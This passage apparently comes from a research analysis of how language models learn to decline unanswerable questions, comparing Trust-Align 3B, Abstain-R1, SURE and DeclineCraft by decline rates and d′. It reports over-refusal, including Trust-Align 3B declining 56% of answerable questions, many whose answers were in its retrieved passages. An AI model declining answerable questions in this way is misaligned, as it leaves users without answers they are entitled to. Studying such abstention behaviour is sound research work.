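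Trust-Align 3B did not decline questions at random. Training cut the share of unanswerable questions it attempted from 64.3% to 10.7%, about a sixth of the earlier figure. If it had refused at random to the same extent, it would have attempted at most about 17% of the answerable questions, but it attempted more than that. Its *d′* after training is about 1.1. The untrained model would have had the same *d′* if it attempted about 93% of the answerable questions.

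The training method explains part of this result, because DeclineCraft lets models use their own knowledge, while Trust-Align trains them to base answers on the documents. But a single search returned the passage with the answer for 91% of the answerable questions, and Trust-Align 3B declined 56% of them. If it had the same passages, missing evidence could account for only about 9 of those 56 points, so it must also have declined many questions whose answers were in its passages.

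Penalizing needless abstention also affects how often a model declines. Without such a penalty, Abstain-R1 declined 36% of answerable questions instead of 20%. But the penalty did not change *d′*, so a better-balanced reward might have given Trust-Align 3B a more useful threshold without improving its ability to tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

The tests probably matter more. SURE and Abstain-R1 had their best results on new questions from the datasets they were trained on. A model can do well on those partly by learning to recognize questions with a deleted number. DeclineCraft's two kinds of question have nearly identical wording and cover a subject that is probably rare in abstention training. Abstain-R1's much smaller gain on Abstain-QA also suggests that the choice of test matters.

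The domain may also set a limit, because careful reasoning can expose a flaw in a maths problem but can't supply a missing fact. On factual questions, Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that the trained model used its own confidence no better than an outside program could.

Nobody has yet tested these explanations by running the same trained models on both kinds of test. Abstain-R1 and the SURE models could be tested on DeclineCraft's Minecraft questions, and Trust-Align 3B on the altered maths problems. If all of them could tell which questions to answer and which to decline only on material like their own training data, the choice of test would explain most of the disagreement. If Abstain-R1 and the SURE models still did well on the Minecraft questions, the training method would explain more of it.
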